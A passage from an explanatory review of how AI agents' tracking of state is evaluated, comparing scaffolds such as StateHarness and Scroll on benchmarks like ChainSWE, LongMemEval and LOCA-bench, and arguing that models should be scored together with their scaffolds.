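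| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE | Tests that passed before and now fail | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE | Average running time | 300 seconds | 383 seconds |

The checks on related code and documentation are the most relevant, because an agent that has forgotten what its edit affects would fail them. The gains came from import statements and documentation, with no improvement in the places that call a changed function. The rise in completed series is less convincing because its percentages match 5 and 6 out of 17, so it may reflect only one more completed series.

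On ChainSWE, the agent broke 44% more tests while fixing only 13% more bugs, so the extra fixes alone don't explain the regressions. But one bad patch can break many tests, as when plain Claude Code broke ten with a single change to sqlglot, a library that translates between database languages. With StateHarness, the agent made a similar change, reran related tests, saw one fail and narrowed the fix. The difference of seven broken tests could therefore come from one or two patches, and Zou and colleagues don't identify its cause.

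An agent may also fail to act on the state it has recorded. In one task, the agent noted that its compression program missed the required figures and might need more tuning, then stopped. Because it had tracked the state correctly, it would have received full marks on a question about the state.

### Scoring the model or the system

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, in proportions that vary by test. Lin and colleagues ran Scroll with six models and changed nothing else:

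| Test | Weakest model | Strongest model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, S version | 88.8 | 94.8 | 6.0 |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | 58.1 | 73.1 | 15.0 |
| LOCA-bench, 256K | 22.7 | 86.7 | 64.0 |

When models can search the history with code, a 35-billion-parameter model scores almost as well on LongMemEval as a much stronger one. A high score shows that the whole system finds old remarks well, which is useful to someone buying a memory system but little help in choosing which model to run in it. LOCA-bench scores differ clearly between models, but they also depend on the scaffold. In the largest environments, Qwen3.8-Max scored from 65.3% to 86.7% depending on how it managed its context.

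LEAPS tests models without tools, which shows whether they can work out a state from text by themselves. That ability matters when no program tracks the state, for example when changes are mentioned in conversation. But a model that fails such a test may still run a warehouse well with a database. Passing also doesn't show that a model will check whether a transfer went through.

An evaluation that claims to show how well an agent tracks state should therefore score the model together with its scaffold, and grade the final state of the environment. To attribute the result to either the model or the scaffold, it has to hold the other fixed. Zou and colleagues kept the same model and changed the scaffold. Chen and colleagues kept the same executor and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, so their scores rank models by how well they summarise, which the models' scores as agents wouldn't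 show. Tasks also need to include state that no tool can return, such as a lead the agent has rejected, or the evaluation will reward only lookup.

For some models, a score without a scaffold would mean little. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to take notes on what they read and then delete the original text from their own context. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over a fixed set of documents, these models reached up to 52% accuracy, compared with about 5% for standard ones. The models learned to delete text through training, but the scaffold provides the tools for taking notes and deleting. A fixed-text test that switched those tools off would therefore not measure the skill the models were trained in.
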